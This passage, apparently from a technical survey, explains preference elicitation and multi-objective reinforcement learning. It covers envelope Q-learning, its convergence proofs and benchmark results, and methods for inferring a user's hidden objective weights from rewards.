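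Boutilier reports that the one-step method asks no questions here and recommends the safe decision. The loop from 2000 would not actually stop, because the expected loss of 0.2 is ten times the tighter threshold. But it would give every question a value of zero, so it could not distinguish useful questions from useless ones.

Boutilier's remedy is to treat the whole interview as a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. This is a Markov decision process whose state the agent cannot see, so the agent keeps a probability distribution over states instead. The hidden state is the user's utility function. The actions are the questions and the final decisions. A final decision ends the process and earns its expected utility, while a question q has the value

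−cost(q) + γ × (expected value of the best action after the answer)

The last term accounts for any further questions, so the system can choose a question because it makes the next one more useful. It stops when no question's expected benefit outweighs the burden of asking it, so it needs no separate stopping threshold.

The problem can't be solved exactly because the utilities and the possible gambles are continuous. Boutilier approximated the values in advance, which took over three hours for a problem with four outcomes, and the system could then choose each question in a few hundredths of a second. But the approximation was crude, and the program often got stuck in loops or asked nonsensical questions. So looking only one step ahead is a weakness in principle, but in 2002 planning further ahead was not clearly better in practice. Nothing in the prenatal results suggests that the women's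 utilities resembled Boutilier's circle, and in the three-plan example the one-step method finds everyone's best plan in two questions.

### Doing without a prior

Many systems have no database of earlier users to learn a prior from. In *Incremental Utility Elicitation with the Minimax Regret Decision Criterion*, Wang and Boutilier keep only the set of utility functions that fit the user's answers so far, without assigning them probabilities. A decision's regret under a utility function is how much worse it is than the best decision under that function. The system finds each decision's largest regret over the set and recommends the decision whose largest regret is smallest.

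This rule chooses B at the start of the three-plan example, with a largest regret of 3 points. The best question is again whether w exceeds 9/17. If the user says yes, A is at most 21/17 (about 1.24) points worse than the best plan, and if the user says no, the same is true of C. Either answer therefore reduces the largest regret from 3 points to about 1.24, and no other split does as well in the worst case.

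In larger problems, every question may have some answer that leaves the worst case unchanged, so no question guarantees an improvement. Wang and Boutilier simulated an agent that bids for three goods at auction, with 27 possible decisions and utilities between 0 and 1. When the agent asked only questions that guaranteed an improvement, it ran out after at most five, with an average regret bound of 0.8. When it instead picked the question with the largest *expected* improvement, the average bound fell below 0.1 within 20 questions, and the true loss fell below 0.1 after five. Computing an expected improvement requires a probability distribution, but the agent uses it only to choose questions. If the distribution is wrong, the user may have to answer more questions, but the regret bound still holds.

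A standard criticism of minimax regret is that it is too cautious. If 99 users in 100 have w = 0.95 and the other has w = 0, the rule still starts with B, which is worth 6.95 to each of the 99, even though A would be worth 9.5 to them. Boutilier, Patrascu and colleagues (2006), in *Constraint-based Optimization and Utility Elicitation using the Minimax Decision Criterion*, reply that a few good questions usually reduce the regret so far that the caution hardly matters. They also argue that realistic priors over utilities are hard to construct and that good average results do little for a user who gets a bad recommendation. Clients who used automated elicitation in procurement, for example, wanted a guaranteed limit on the savings they might be missing.

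Their reply works only if the user will answer enough questions. If the user will answer only two or three, a decent prior helps a lot, and the prenatal study had one. A regret bound would have revealed a loss like the largest one, 0.28, before the woman acted on the advice.

### When people answer inconsistently

All these methods rely on people's answers, which there is good reason to doubt. Chajewska and colleagues acknowledge that different elicitation techniques give very different results for the same person, that many people contradict themselves even after training, and that the order in which an interviewer tries values of p affects the final number. The women in San Francisco rated outcomes both by standard gamble and on a visual scale, and Chajewska and Koller treated the two sets as separate databases because the methods are known to disagree so much. Interviewers also told them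 that inconsistent answers become much more common after the first few questions, as people tire.

The 2000 method asks few questions, so people have less time to tire, and it tends to ask easy ones. People answer most reliably when p is far from the point where they would be indifferent. The average distance from that point was 0.41 for the first question, 0.21 for the second and 0.13 for the third. Over 20 questions the average was 0.21, so the questions did not keep getting harder after the third.

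However, the method assumes every answer is correct, so a single wrong answer permanently rules out the woman's true utility function. The 2001 method for learning from observed choices has the same problem. Boutilier instead gives each type of question a fixed probability of a wrong answer, so an answer makes some utility functions less likely without ruling them out.

How much wrong answers reduce a question's value depends on who gives them. If every user has a 10% chance of answering the question about A and C wrongly, its value drops from 0.88 to 0.46. If users instead follow the softmax model with β = 1, they err mostly when A and C are nearly equal to them. About 8% of answers are then wrong, but the question is still worth 0.79. When a question is set at the point where two strategies tie, the users most likely to answer wrongly are those who lose least from choosing the wrong strategy.

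Systematic distortions are harder to deal with. The standard gamble assumes that people weigh probabilities as expected utility theory says they should. If someone gives too much weight to a small chance of death, they will refuse gambles that their utilities favour, and the system will overestimate how much they value the certain outcome. Asking more questions of the same kind would not correct the error. One remedy is to model the distortion. In *Dynamic Experiments for Estimating Preferences*, Toubia, Johnson and colleagues choose questions adaptively to estimate the parameters of cumulative prospect theory, a descriptive theory of choice in which people misweight probabilities and treat losses differently from gains.

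The prenatal experiments cannot show how well any of these replies work, because the simulated women always answered in line with their recorded utilities. The figures of 2.3–3.9 and 5.9–9.0 questions are therefore best read as the number needed when the person answering is perfectly consistent.

### What each new person costs

The system has to question each new patient, but it can reuse the prior and the model of the tests. It must find the best strategy again after every answer, and for every utility function it samples to estimate the loss. This is practical because the prenatal decision tree is small and all its probabilities are known. In a task where finding one good policy takes hours of trial and error, the user would wait days between questions unless the system had computed the policies beforehand.

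## Training one policy for every weighting of the objectives

Yang and colleagues compute the policies in the learning phase and store them all in a single neural network. Earlier methods either trained one compromise policy for everybody or kept a separate policy for each weighting, and the number of policies can grow quickly with the size of the task.

### Which policies are worth learning

The task is a multi-objective Markov decision process, which differs from an ordinary one in having a vector reward r(s, a) and a set of possible preference weights w.

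One return dominates another if it is at least as high on every objective and higher on at least one. The Pareto frontier is the set of returns that no other return dominates. In the three-plan example, A (10, 0), B (7, 6) and C (2, 9) are all on it. A fourth plan, K, with return (8, 3) would also be on it, because A does worse on the second objective and B and C do worse on the first. But K is worth 8w + 3(1 − w) = 3 + 5w, and for every w some other plan is worth more. K comes closest at w = 2/3, where it is worth 6.33 and A and B are each worth 6.67.

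The convex coverage set contains only the returns that are best for at least one choice of weights, so it includes A, B and C but not K. Each plan's utility is a straight line when plotted against w, and the best available utility is the upper edge of these lines, which follows 9 − 7w, then 6 + w, then 10w as w increases. This edge is the "envelope" in envelope Q-learning. *The Max-Min Formulation of Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves that the optimal value in a multi-objective decision process is always convex and piecewise linear in the weights, as it is here.

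K is the best plan for a user who needs at least 8 on the first objective and then wants as much as possible on the second. But training only for weighted sums gives an agent no incentive to learn it.

### Borrowing from another weighting

Ordinary Q-learning keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the expected return from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. After each move it shifts the estimate towards a target, which is the reward it just received plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state:

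r + γ max Q(s′, a′)

With several objectives, the network takes the state and the objectives' weights as inputs. For each action, it outputs a vector Q(s, a, w) containing the expected total reward for each objective.

Abels, Roijers and colleagues (2018), in *Dynamic Weights in Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a network of this kind for tasks in which the weights change over time, such as steering a mining cart while ore prices fluctuate. Their target finds the best next action under w, and uses the network's vector for that action at the same w:

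y = r + γ Q(s′, a\*, w), where a\* maximises w · Q(s′, a′, w)

Yang and colleagues call this the scalarised update. Their own envelope update also searches over other weights:

y = r + γ Q(s′, a\*, w\*), where a\* and w\* together maximise w · Q(s′, a′, w′)

The weights w still do the scoring. The other weights w′ only give access to more of the network's entries.

Suppose the agent is learning for w = 0.5 and its next state is where it must choose a plan. Its best entry for w = 0.5 is (10, 0), worth 5, because it has not yet connected that weighting with plan B. But it has already found B while practising for w = 0.6, and its entry there is (7, 6), which is worth 6.5 at w = 0.5. If the immediate reward is zero and γ is 0.9, the scalarised target is (9, 0), worth 4.5, and the envelope target is (6.3, 5.4), worth 5.85.

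The scalarised learner can also find B for w = 0.5, given enough practice. Once both learners have the optimal values, the entry for each weighting is already the best one for it, so in theory the envelope update speeds up learning without improving the final result. It is also more optimistic, and if the entry for another weighting is too high by mistake, the update copies the error.

### The convergence results

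Let T stand for the envelope update applied to every state, action and weighting at once, averaging over the possible next states. Yang and colleagues measure the distance between two tables of estimates by the largest difference in utility anywhere in them:

d(Q, Q′) = max |w · (Q(s, a, w) − Q′(s, a, w))|

They prove that the optimal values Q\* are a fixed point, meaning that the update leaves them unchanged, and that the update is a contraction, meaning that it brings any two tables closer together:

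TQ\* = Q\*

d(TQ, TQ′) ≤ γ d(Q, Q′)

Each round therefore multiplies the distance to Q\* by at most γ. With γ = 0.9, 22 rounds reduce the distance to less than a tenth of its original value.

However, two different tables can be at distance zero. At w = 2/3, one table might contain A's return and another B's, and both returns are worth 6.67. Yang and colleagues therefore extend the usual fixed-point theorem and conclude that repeated updates lead to a table that is as good as Q\* for every weighting, though not necessarily identical to it.

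*Provable Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning with Generative Models* (2020) points out that the exact update requires known transition probabilities. The update also needs an entry for every possible weighting. The practical algorithm has neither, and approximates the update with a neural network. If the network always came within ε of the correct update, the final error would be at most ε/(1 − γ), or ten times ε when γ is 0.9, but the network isn't guaranteed to come that close.

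### The training loop

The algorithm repeats four steps.

1. Draw some weights at random and play an episode with them, usually taking the action with the highest w · Q(s, a, w) and sometimes a random one.
2. Store each transition: the state, the action, the vector reward and the next state.
3. Draw a batch of stored transitions and a fresh batch of weights. Pair every transition with every weighting, and compute the envelope target for each pair, searching only the weights in the batch.
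4. Adjust the network towards the targets.

The agent can reuse a transition for any weighting because the weights affect which action it chooses but not what the action does. For example, a conversation from when the restaurant hotline was training for brevity also shows how callers respond, which is useful for a caller who mainly wants success. In the dialogue experiments, each update paired 64 transitions with 32 weightings to give 2,048 training examples.

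The training error has two parts:

L_A = average of ‖y − Q(s, a, w)‖²

L_B = average of |w · y − w · Q(s, a, w)|

L_A compares whole vectors and L_B compares only their utilities. If the target is (7, 6), the prediction is (6, 7) and w is 0.5, then L_A is 2 and L_B is 0. L_A has many local minima in which training can get stuck, because the best return jumps when a change in the weights makes a different policy best. L_B has fewer local minima, but too many wrong vectors give a loss of 0. The algorithm therefore minimises (1 − λ)L_A + λL_B and gradually raises λ from 0 to 1, so the network first learns realistic returns and then improves their utility.

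### Treasure, fruit, restaurants and Mario

Yang and colleagues tested the algorithm in four domains:

- **Deep Sea Treasure.** A submarine on a 10 × 11 grid looks for one of ten treasures, and the more valuable ones are further away. The objectives are time and treasure. Researchers designed the original version to expose the weakness of linear weights, but Yang and colleagues changed it so that its frontier has no points like K.
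- **Fruit Tree Navigation.** The agent turns left or right at each of six forks and reaches one of 64 fruits, each with different amounts of six nutrients. Every fruit is best for some weighting.
- **Dialogue.** This is the restaurant hotline, with a simulated caller and a 15% rate of recognition errors.
- **Super Mario.** The agent sees video frames from the first stage of the game. Its five objectives are progress, time, staying alive, coins and defeating enemies.

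There were three baselines. Multi-objective fitted Q-iteration uses a large linear model instead of a neural network. Optimistic linear support trains a network at one weighting after another, choosing weightings where the policies trained so far tie (3/8 and 2/3 in the three-plan example). Finding these ties becomes infeasible with more than three objectives. The third baseline uses the scalarised update and, like the envelope method, reuses transitions across weightings.

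Coverage in the table below is an F1 score, which combines the share of the agent's solutions that belong to the convex coverage set with the share of the set that the agent found. Adaptation error is the agent's average relative shortfall from the best possible utility when it receives the weights.

| Method | Treasure: coverage | Treasure: error | Fruit: coverage | Fruit: error | Dialogue: utility | Mario: utility |
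|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted Q-iteration | 0.639 | 139.6 | 0.197 | 0.176 | 2.17 | – |
| Optimistic linear support | 0.751 | 34.63 | – | – | 2.53 | – |
| Scalarised | 0.989 | 0.165 | 0.914 | 0.016 | 2.38 | 162.7 ± 77.7 |
| Envelope | 0.994 | 0.152 | 0.987 | 0.006 | 2.65 | 321.2 ± 146.9 |

The envelope method has the best figure in every column, although the scalarised method nearly matches it on Deep Sea Treasure. On that task, the envelope network's predictions were less accurate than the scalarised network's (0.850 against 0.950, where 1 is perfect), possibly because of the envelope method's optimism.

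In Fruit Tree Navigation, any fruit counts as a correct solution, so the coverage score depends only on how many the agent finds. A score of 0.987 corresponds to about 62 of the 64 fruits, and 0.914 to about 54. Both methods found nearly all the fruits on a 32-fruit tree. With 128 fruits and the same 5,000 training episodes, coverage fell to 0.800 for the envelope method and 0.683 for the scalarised one, or about 85 and 66 fruits. The envelope method's lead grew, but it still missed a third of the optimal policies.

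The experiments show that the envelope method works better as a whole, but they don't isolate the contribution of the envelope update. Yang and colleagues also trained both methods on the 64-fruit tree with a single weighting in each batch. The envelope update then has no other weights to search, so it should lose its advantage, yet the envelope method's coverage was 0.924 against 0.625 for the scalarised one. This may be because their scalarised network outputs a single utility for each action, while their envelope network outputs a vector. (The network that Abels and colleagues designed also outputs vectors, so the baseline is not quite their method.) There is some evidence that the update helps, since going from one weighting per batch to four raised the envelope method's adaptation score from 0.76 to 0.91, and the scalarised method's only from 0.70 to 0.77.

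The large gap between the methods on Super Mario is only about 2.1 standard errors, since each method had five runs and the scores varied widely. Yang and colleagues report significance at the 5% level, which these figures support only for a one-sided test. The envelope agent's advantage also depends on the weights. It scored 601 to the scalarised agent's 317 when progress and time each had half the weight, but 320 to 302 when all five objectives had equal weight. This makes some sense, since an agent with a single compromise policy should do best when the user wants a compromise.

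In the dialogue task, a fixed policy trained with 80% of the weight on brevity achieved an average utility of 2.53 across callers with different weights. That is more than the scalarised method and only 0.12 less than the envelope method, with a reported spread of 0.22 on each figure. The envelope agent does adapt, since its success rate rises as callers put more weight on success. But a good compromise policy gets most of the available utility here, as always choosing B does in the three-plan example.

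### Later comparisons

Envelope Q-learning is sensitive to its settings. *Hyperparameter Optimization for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2023) found that the algorithm barely improved during training with the default settings of a standard software library. After tuning, it performed almost as well as a newer method, GPI-PD, which had not been tuned in the same way. A poor result for the 2019 algorithm in a later paper may therefore be due to the settings as much as the method.

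GPI-PD also uses entries from other weightings, but it does so when it acts. According to Bonin, Strickland and Durand (2026), in *On Preference Coverage Collapse from Hindsight Relabeling in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, GPI-PD scores the entries for a stored set of weightings with the user's weights and takes the action with the highest score. With the entries from the earlier example, it would choose B for w = 0.5 immediately. The 2019 agent uses only the entry for the user's own weights when it acts, so it can't choose B until training has carried B over to that entry.

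The envelope update also needs a finite list of actions, because it compares every one. A robot that can apply any amount of force to a joint has no such list. On two tasks with continuous actions, envelope Q-learning therefore used only 5 or 11 levels for each dimension of the action. *Q-Pensieve* (2022), which reuses earlier snapshots of its own Q-network, outperformed it by a large margin on both.

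*A Reward-Free Viewpoint on Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Hung and colleagues, ICLR 2026) starts from the more general problem of reward-free reinforcement learning, in which an agent explores without any reward so that it can later optimize any reward function. The multi-objective problem is a special case because each weighting of the known objectives defines one reward function.

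Their method learns two networks, F and B. The product F(s, a, z) · B(s′, a′) estimates how much the agent will visit s′ and take a′ there in the future, where z is a code for the task. When a user gives weights w, the agent computes the code from its stored experience:

z = average of B(s, a) × (w · r(s, a))

The estimated value of an action is then F(s, a, z) · z, and the agent needs no further training. Like Weng's calculation, this one computes expected visits first and applies the rewards later.

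This approach performs poorly without modification, probably because an agent that explores without rewards spends too much time in places nobody cares about. Chen and colleagues therefore use sampled weights to guide the exploration. They also compute z from small random batches of experience, which add noise and so give the agent a wider range of tasks. With two objectives, the exact values of z all lie in a plane in a high-dimensional space, so training only on them would give the agent very little variety.

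Chen and colleagues compared their method with about ten others, including envelope Q-learning, on simulated robots with two to five objectives. They trained every method for 3 million steps and tuned the settings of the other methods as well as their own. Their method had the best or nearly the best average utility on every task, and each of the others did as well or better on fewer than half of 500 random weightings. They acknowledge that their method still needs better exploration for complex tasks and for tasks where rewards are rare.

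An agent can score well on some of these benchmarks without responding to its user's weights. *Controllability in preference-conditioned multi-objective reinforcement learning* (de las Heras Molins, Yalcinkaya and colleagues, 2026) compared an agent that takes weights as an input with agents that ignore them. In a battle-arena game, an ordinary agent trained on equal weights had an expected utility of 2.31, against 1.69 for the adaptive agent. The usual formula for expected utility credits each user with the best of all the returns the agent produced, even if the agent produced that return for somebody else. Coverage has the same weakness, but the adaptation error and average utility in the 2019 paper do not, because they use the return that the agent achieved for the weights it received.

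De las Heras Molins and colleagues propose a direct test, the rank correlation between an objective's weight and its return. For their adaptive agent, the correlation was between 0.70 and 0.87 for all three objectives in Tetris. In the battle-arena game, it was only 0.06 for one objective, so changing that objective's weight made almost no difference to its return.

### Preferences that no weighting describes

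All the methods above use weighted sums, which *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) calls "by far the most popular" way to combine objectives. But people's preferences may not be linear, in which case the agent will never learn plans that some of them want, such as K.

Choosing at random between A and B makes K unnecessary if the user cares only about averages. An agent that picks A a third of the time and B otherwise gets (8, 4) on average, which dominates K's (8, 3). *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* (2024) states more generally that if policies may be random, linear weights can reach every Pareto-optimal policy. This result is also about averages. A user who needs at least 8 on the first objective every time would get only 7 whenever the agent picks B, which is two thirds of the time.

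The mixture is optimal only at w = 2/3, where A, B and every mixture of them are tied, so the weights alone don't single out that mixture. According to Bonin and colleagues, the CAPQL algorithm adds a bonus for unpredictability, which breaks the ties and makes the returns change smoothly with the weights.

Another option is to change the formula. *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* recommends Tchebycheff scalarisation, which multiplies each return's shortfall from an ideal point by a weight and minimises the largest result. If the ideal point is (10, 9) and the weights are 0.75 and 0.25, K falls short by 2 and 6, so both of its weighted shortfalls are 1.5. The largest weighted shortfall is 2.25 for A and for B, and 6 for C, so the method selects K.

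A user might also want to maximise whichever objective does worse. *The Max-Min Formulation of Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* shows that, for average returns, linear weights can still solve this problem. The agent finds the weighting at which the best achievable utility is lowest. In our example, this is the bottom of the envelope, at w = 3/8, where the utility is 6.375. Choosing B seven times in eight and C otherwise yields an average of 6.375 on both objectives. A user who cares about the worse objective on each occasion does better taking B every time, because the mixture would give them an average utility of only 5.5.

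The problem is harder when a person has no exchange rate between the objectives. Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026) argue in *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* that someone who declines to choose between a faster and a safer drive may be rational. Any fixed set of weights would rank one drive above the other or score them equally, and this person accepts neither. The agent can still show them the convex coverage set, but it can't choose from it for them.

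### Who chooses the objectives

Even a user with linear preferences can only express them over the designer's list of objectives. If a caller to the hotline cares about politeness, no weighting of success and brevity captures that. The designer also has to write a reward for each objective, and can get it wrong. In a multi-objective version of the game Snake, de las Heras Molins and colleagues found a correlation of −0.66 between the weight on one objective and the return on it, so users who asked for more of it tended to get less. They suspect a problem with the reward design.

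The reward-free method makes it easier to add objectives. Chen and colleagues used it to train an agent on a one-legged robot with two objectives, then added others, such as jump height, without retraining, and the agent still performed well. Someone had to write the new rewards, though, and the agent can only draw on experience of states it visited in training. A designer could also try to learn the objectives from people's comparisons, as Drago and colleagues do, but their method still assumes that the designer knows how many there are.

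### Practice for users who do not exist

If every user has a weight between 0.4 and 0.6, they all want plan B, so an agent doesn't need to learn A and C. Abels and colleagues object to training in advance for a related reason. When the weights change during a task and the agent's performance counts from the start, they argue, it should train for the current weights rather than for weights that may never come up. Their agent trains on the current weights and on some it has encountered before.

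Yang and colleagues assume a different situation, in which computing power is plentiful before deployment and further learning is impossible afterwards. Training for every weighting in advance makes sense there, but it gets harder as the number of objectives grows. If weights vary in steps of 0.1, there are 11 possible weightings of two objectives and 3,003 of six. *From Intents to Actions* (2026), which considers envelope Q-learning for managing telecom networks, argues that a single agent has to explore all combinations of states, actions and weights, and covers them poorly.

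However, the agent may not need to train on every weighting. Chen and colleagues trained their method on only one weighting for each objective alone and one with equal weights, which makes three weightings for two objectives and six for five. Its performance across all weightings hardly changed, while the two strongest competing methods became noticeably worse. The 2019 algorithm also lets the designer choose the distribution from which it draws weights, so a designer who knows something about the users can concentrate training on the likely weights.

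But concentrating training on too few weightings can seriously harm performance. In one popular shortcut, the method replaces the weights that the agent was asked to serve with the trade-off it actually achieved in each episode, and trains on those. If a simulated robot that should balance speed against energy falls over after a few steps, the shortcut treats the trade-off in those steps as what the user wanted. Bonin and colleagues tested the shortcut in 36 combinations of algorithm and task, and found that it made performance worse in 19 and better in only one. In those 19, the agent gave users less than 90% of their normal utility on an average of 69% of the possible weightings.

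The 2019 algorithm avoids this problem because it draws its replacement weights independently of what the agent achieved. Bonin and colleagues repaired the shortcut simply by mixing 75% requested weights with 25% achieved ones. This restored performance in 16 of the 19 cases and cut the share of neglected weightings from 69% to 6%. In one of the tasks, replacing half of the requested weights did no harm, and performance collapsed only when the agent replaced nearly all of them.

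## Inferring hidden weights from rewards alone

An agent that has trained for every weighting still has to find out which one applies to its current user. In the hardest case that Yang and colleagues consider, the agent sees only a scalar reward that combines the objectives using unknown weights. It gets no demonstrations or answers to questions about preferences.

### Searching with a frozen policy

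The network stays frozen during adaptation. The agent searches only for the preference weights to feed into it, so with six objectives it has to find six numbers that sum to 1.

The agent keeps a bell curve over possible weights, truncated so that every draw is non-negative and sums to 1. The curve has an adjustable mean for each objective, μ₁ to μₘ, and a fixed spread σ. The agent looks for the means that maximise

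E over w ~ D(μ₁, …, μₘ; σ) of [ E(r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … | policy for w) ]

where D is the truncated bell curve and the r's are the scalar rewards of the new task. In other words, it draws some weights, runs the policy for those weights and records the return. The best means are those that give the highest return on average.

The three-plan example suggests why a bell curve helps. To a user with w = 0.5, plans A, B and C are worth 5, 6.5 and 5.5. If the agent feeds in a weight below 3/8, the network carries out C and the return is 5.5. Between 3/8 and 2/3 the return is 6.5, and above 2/3 it is 5. The return is flat except at these two thresholds, so the agent can't use its slope to decide whether to raise or lower the weight. Averaging the return over a bell curve of weights smooths out the steps and gives the agent a slope to follow.

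Yang and colleagues maximize the return using REINFORCE, a policy gradient method, combined with random search. In its usual form, REINFORCE moves the mean towards the weights it has just drawn if the return was better than usual, and away from them if it was worse. On its own, REINFORCE can get stuck. If the mean starts at 0.9 and σ is 0.1, only about 1% of draws are low enough to produce plan B, so the agent would most likely get a return of 5 in all 15 episodes. A few random tries elsewhere would soon find B.

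### Fruit and Mario with hidden weights

The first test used six tasks on the 64-fruit tree. In each task only one nutrient mattered, and the agent had 15 episodes to discover which.

| Nutrient that mattered | Inferred weight on it | Largest weight on another nutrient |
|---|---|---|
| Protein | 0.96 | 0.04 (fats) |
| Carbs | 0.91 | 0.09 (water) |
| Fats | 0.95 | 0.05 (protein) |
| Vitamins | 0.75 | 0.14 (protein) |
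| Minerals | 0.75 | 0.16 (water) |
| Water | 0.95 | 0.05 (carbs) |

The right nutrient received the largest weight every time, averaging 0.88, even though fewer than a quarter of the fruits can be tried in 15 episodes.

The second test used five variants of Super Mario, each rewarding one of the five objectives. The agent had 100 episodes per variant, which Yang and colleagues say is far too few to train an ordinary agent, even one pretrained on other tasks. They ran the same search on the agent they had trained with the scalarised update.

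| Objective rewarded | Envelope agent: weight on it | Envelope agent: largest weight | Scalarised agent: weight on it | Scalarised agent: largest weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progress | 0.53 | 0.53 (progress) | 0.23 | 0.34 (staying alive) |
| Time | 0.22 | 0.25 (staying alive) | 0.14 | 0.28 (staying alive) |
| Staying alive | 0.35 | 0.35 (staying alive) | 0.09 | 0.38 (coins) |
| Coins | 0.70 | 0.70 (coins) | 0.12 | 0.35 (staying alive) |
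| Enemies | 0.23 | 0.39 (coins) | 0.07 | 0.34 (coins) |

Yang and colleagues conclude from both tests that the inferred weights are "concentrated on the diagonal", meaning on the right objectives. That description fits the fruit results but is generous for the Mario results, where the envelope agent's largest weight is on the wrong objective in two of the five variants. Random guessing would get at least three of the five right about 6% of the time. In the time variant, the inferred weights range from 0.14 to 0.25, close to an equal split. The time penalty is small, so perhaps the returns hardly differed between policies and gave the search little information.

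The envelope agent still did much better than the scalarised one. It put an average weight of 0.41 on the right objective, compared with 0.13 for the scalarised agent, which put its largest weight on the wrong objective in every variant. Equal weights, which need no search, would have put 0.2 on the right objective.

In their supplementary material, Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the inferred weights are not exactly the true ones. They attribute the errors to the agent not having learned every policy perfectly and to the possibility that similar weights lead to policies with the same expected return. If the second explanation is right, the errors may be harmless. For example, an agent that mostly pursues coins might defeat as many enemies as one that pursues enemies. Comparing the returns after adaptation with the best possible returns would test this, but the paper reports only the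 weights.

The tests also cover only extreme preferences, which Yang and colleagues chose because they make the agents' behaviour easy to interpret. A caller to the hotline who wants some success and some brevity has weights between these extremes, and the results don't show how well the search would find such weights.

### Weights that work and weights that are true

Maximising the return cannot distinguish between weights that share a best plan. A network carries out plan B whether it receives 0.4 or 0.65, so the return is the same. If σ is very small, every mean between 3/8 and 2/3 is therefore equally good.

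With σ = 0.1, there is a single best mean for each user, but it differs from the user's weight. For users with weights of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6, the best means are about 0.44, 0.51 and 0.56. The search settles on the mean whose draws are least likely to select a plan worth much less to the user. For the user with w = 0.4, plan A is worth only 4 and C is worth 6.2, so the best mean is well away from A's range and close to C's. A mean of 0.44 is therefore a safe setting for the network rather than an estimate of what the user wants, and it works well for the user as long as the available plans stay the same.

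Yang and colleagues also ran the search on the original Mario game, with the game's own score as the reward. It assigned a weight of 0.37 to progress and 0.23 to time. They point out that human players also hurry towards the flag for its large bonus. But moving right earns no points in itself, so the weights the search found produce a high score without describing what the score rewards.

Engineers can also use weights explicitly as controls, rather than to represent anyone's preferences. *Transporting Unsecured Stacked Payloads with a Quadrupedal Robot via Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains a four-legged robot on several objectives, freezes the policy, and then trains a second network to choose new weights as conditions change. A penalty on the squared change in the weights discourages sudden switches, and it weakens when the robot's posture or commands change quickly.

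### What the size of a return reveals

The search uses returns only to tell which weights do better, but the size of a return also carries information. If the agent knows that plan B yields (7, 6), it knows that B is worth 6 + w to the user. A single noiseless return of 6.5 then shows that w = 0.5, whereas a demonstration of B would show only that w lies between 3/8 and 2/3.

The 2019 agent's network predicts a vector return for every weighting, which is most of what this calculation requires, but the search does not use those predictions. On the fruit tree, each fruit would give one equation in the six unknown weights, and the weights sum to 1, so five fruits with sufficiently different nutrients would determine all six. Because the network's predictions are imperfect, the agent would need more than five episodes, but it had 15 available.

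Noise makes some plans much more informative than others. If w rises by 0.1, the value of A rises by 1 and the value of B by only 0.1. If the noise in each return has a standard deviation of 1, one return from A gives w to within about 0.1, while one from B gives it to within about 1, which is useless for a number between 0 and 1. The agent would have to carry out B 100 times to learn as much as from carrying out A once.

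But a user with w = 0.5 loses 1.5 points when the agent tries A, and gains nothing later because B was already the right choice. If the agent starts with a uniform prior on w, trying A instead of B also loses 1.5 points on average. The agent then gains about 1 point in each later episode by choosing a better plan, so it recovers the loss after two more episodes. Preference elicitation involves the same calculation, with the user's time in place of the lost points.

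*Provably Efficient Multi-Objective Bandit Algorithms under Preference-Centric Customization* (2025) studies this trade-off in bandit problems, where the agent repeatedly picks one option and its choice does not affect which options come next. The algorithm estimates the user's preferences while trying to maximise the overall reward. In simulations with stable preferences, it modelled the users effectively.

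### Fitting the weights by regression

*Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (Barreto, Dabney and colleagues, 2016) had already set out a method that uses the size of each reward. It assumes that the reward at each step is a weighted sum of features, r = φ · w, and that only w changes between tasks. For any policy, the successor features of an action, ψ(s, a), are Abbeel and Ng's feature expectations counted from that action onwards, so the value of the action is ψ(s, a) · w. If the features are the objectives, ψ is the vector return that the 2019 network predicts. An agent can learn ψ with ordinary reinforcement learning methods, because each feature can be treated as a reward.

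When a new task arrives, the agent has to find only w. It records the features and the reward at each step and picks the weights that minimise

Σ (rₜ − φₜ · w)²

Inferring the weights from observed rewards is ordinary regression. Suppose a caller to the restaurant hotline puts 70% of the weight on success, and the hotline somehow receives the caller's scalar reward after every turn. Each turn before the end of the call gives a reward of −0.3, so the first turn of the first call reveals the weights. Luck does not distort the estimate, because the agent sees which features occurred.

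Regression can learn even from a failed episode. Suppose an agent in the enemies variant of Mario runs a long way and collects coins but defeats no enemies, so its return is zero. A search for higher returns shows only that the weights the agent was using did badly, while regression learns that progress and coins have zero weight.

To act, the agent scores its stored policies under the new w and takes the best action, as GPI-PD does. Barreto and colleagues call this rule generalised policy improvement. If the stored values are all within ε of the truth, the resulting policy is at most 2ε/(1 − γ) worse than the best stored one in every state. With γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1, that is 2 points. If the values are exact, the new policy is never worse than the best stored one, and it can be better because it can switch between stored policies during the task. When the task involves only one choice, the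 rule cannot improve on the best stored policy, so an agent that has stored only plans A and C will give C to a user with w = 0.5 and never discover B.

Barreto and colleagues point out that the weighted sum is not a restrictive assumption, since one of the features could be the reward itself. But this doesn't help an agent whose features were chosen before the user arrived.

### When the best fit picks the wrong policy

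If the user again cares only about whichever objective comes out worse, A, B and C are worth 0, 6 and 2. An agent tries all three and fits the formulas 10w, 6 + w and 9 − 7w to these returns. The best fit is w ≈ 0.33, which makes C look like the best plan, so the agent chooses C even though it has already seen C return 2 and B return 6. The 2019 search would settle on B, because it only compares returns and doesn't need the user's utility to be linear.

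The same problem arises in zero-shot reinforcement learning, a form of reward-free learning in which the agent must produce a good policy for a new reward function without further training. (Chen and colleagues note that reward-free and multi-objective reinforcement learning developed separately.) The trained systems are sometimes called behavioural foundation models. Most summarise a task as a short vector that plays the role of w, and compute it by least squares from a set of states and their rewards.

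*Task Inference Beyond Least Squares in Behavioral Foundation Models* (2026) argues that least squares minimises the reward error across all the states in the data but does not guarantee the best policy, because the fitted reward differs from the true one and the states that the policy visits differ from those in the data. Its proposed remedy still works offline, without further episodes.

Another remedy is to search for a better policy. *Fast Adaptation with Behavioral Foundation Models* (2025) found that these models already contain better policies than the ones their inference procedures select. The proposed method searches over the task vector for a higher return, much as the 2019 method searches over weights, though the 2019 method doesn't use regression first. In navigation and locomotion tasks, it improved on the zero-shot policies of four existing methods by 10–40% within a few tens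 of episodes. It seems sensible to use regression to get close quickly and then search to correct for what the features don't capture.

### Learning which rewards to look for

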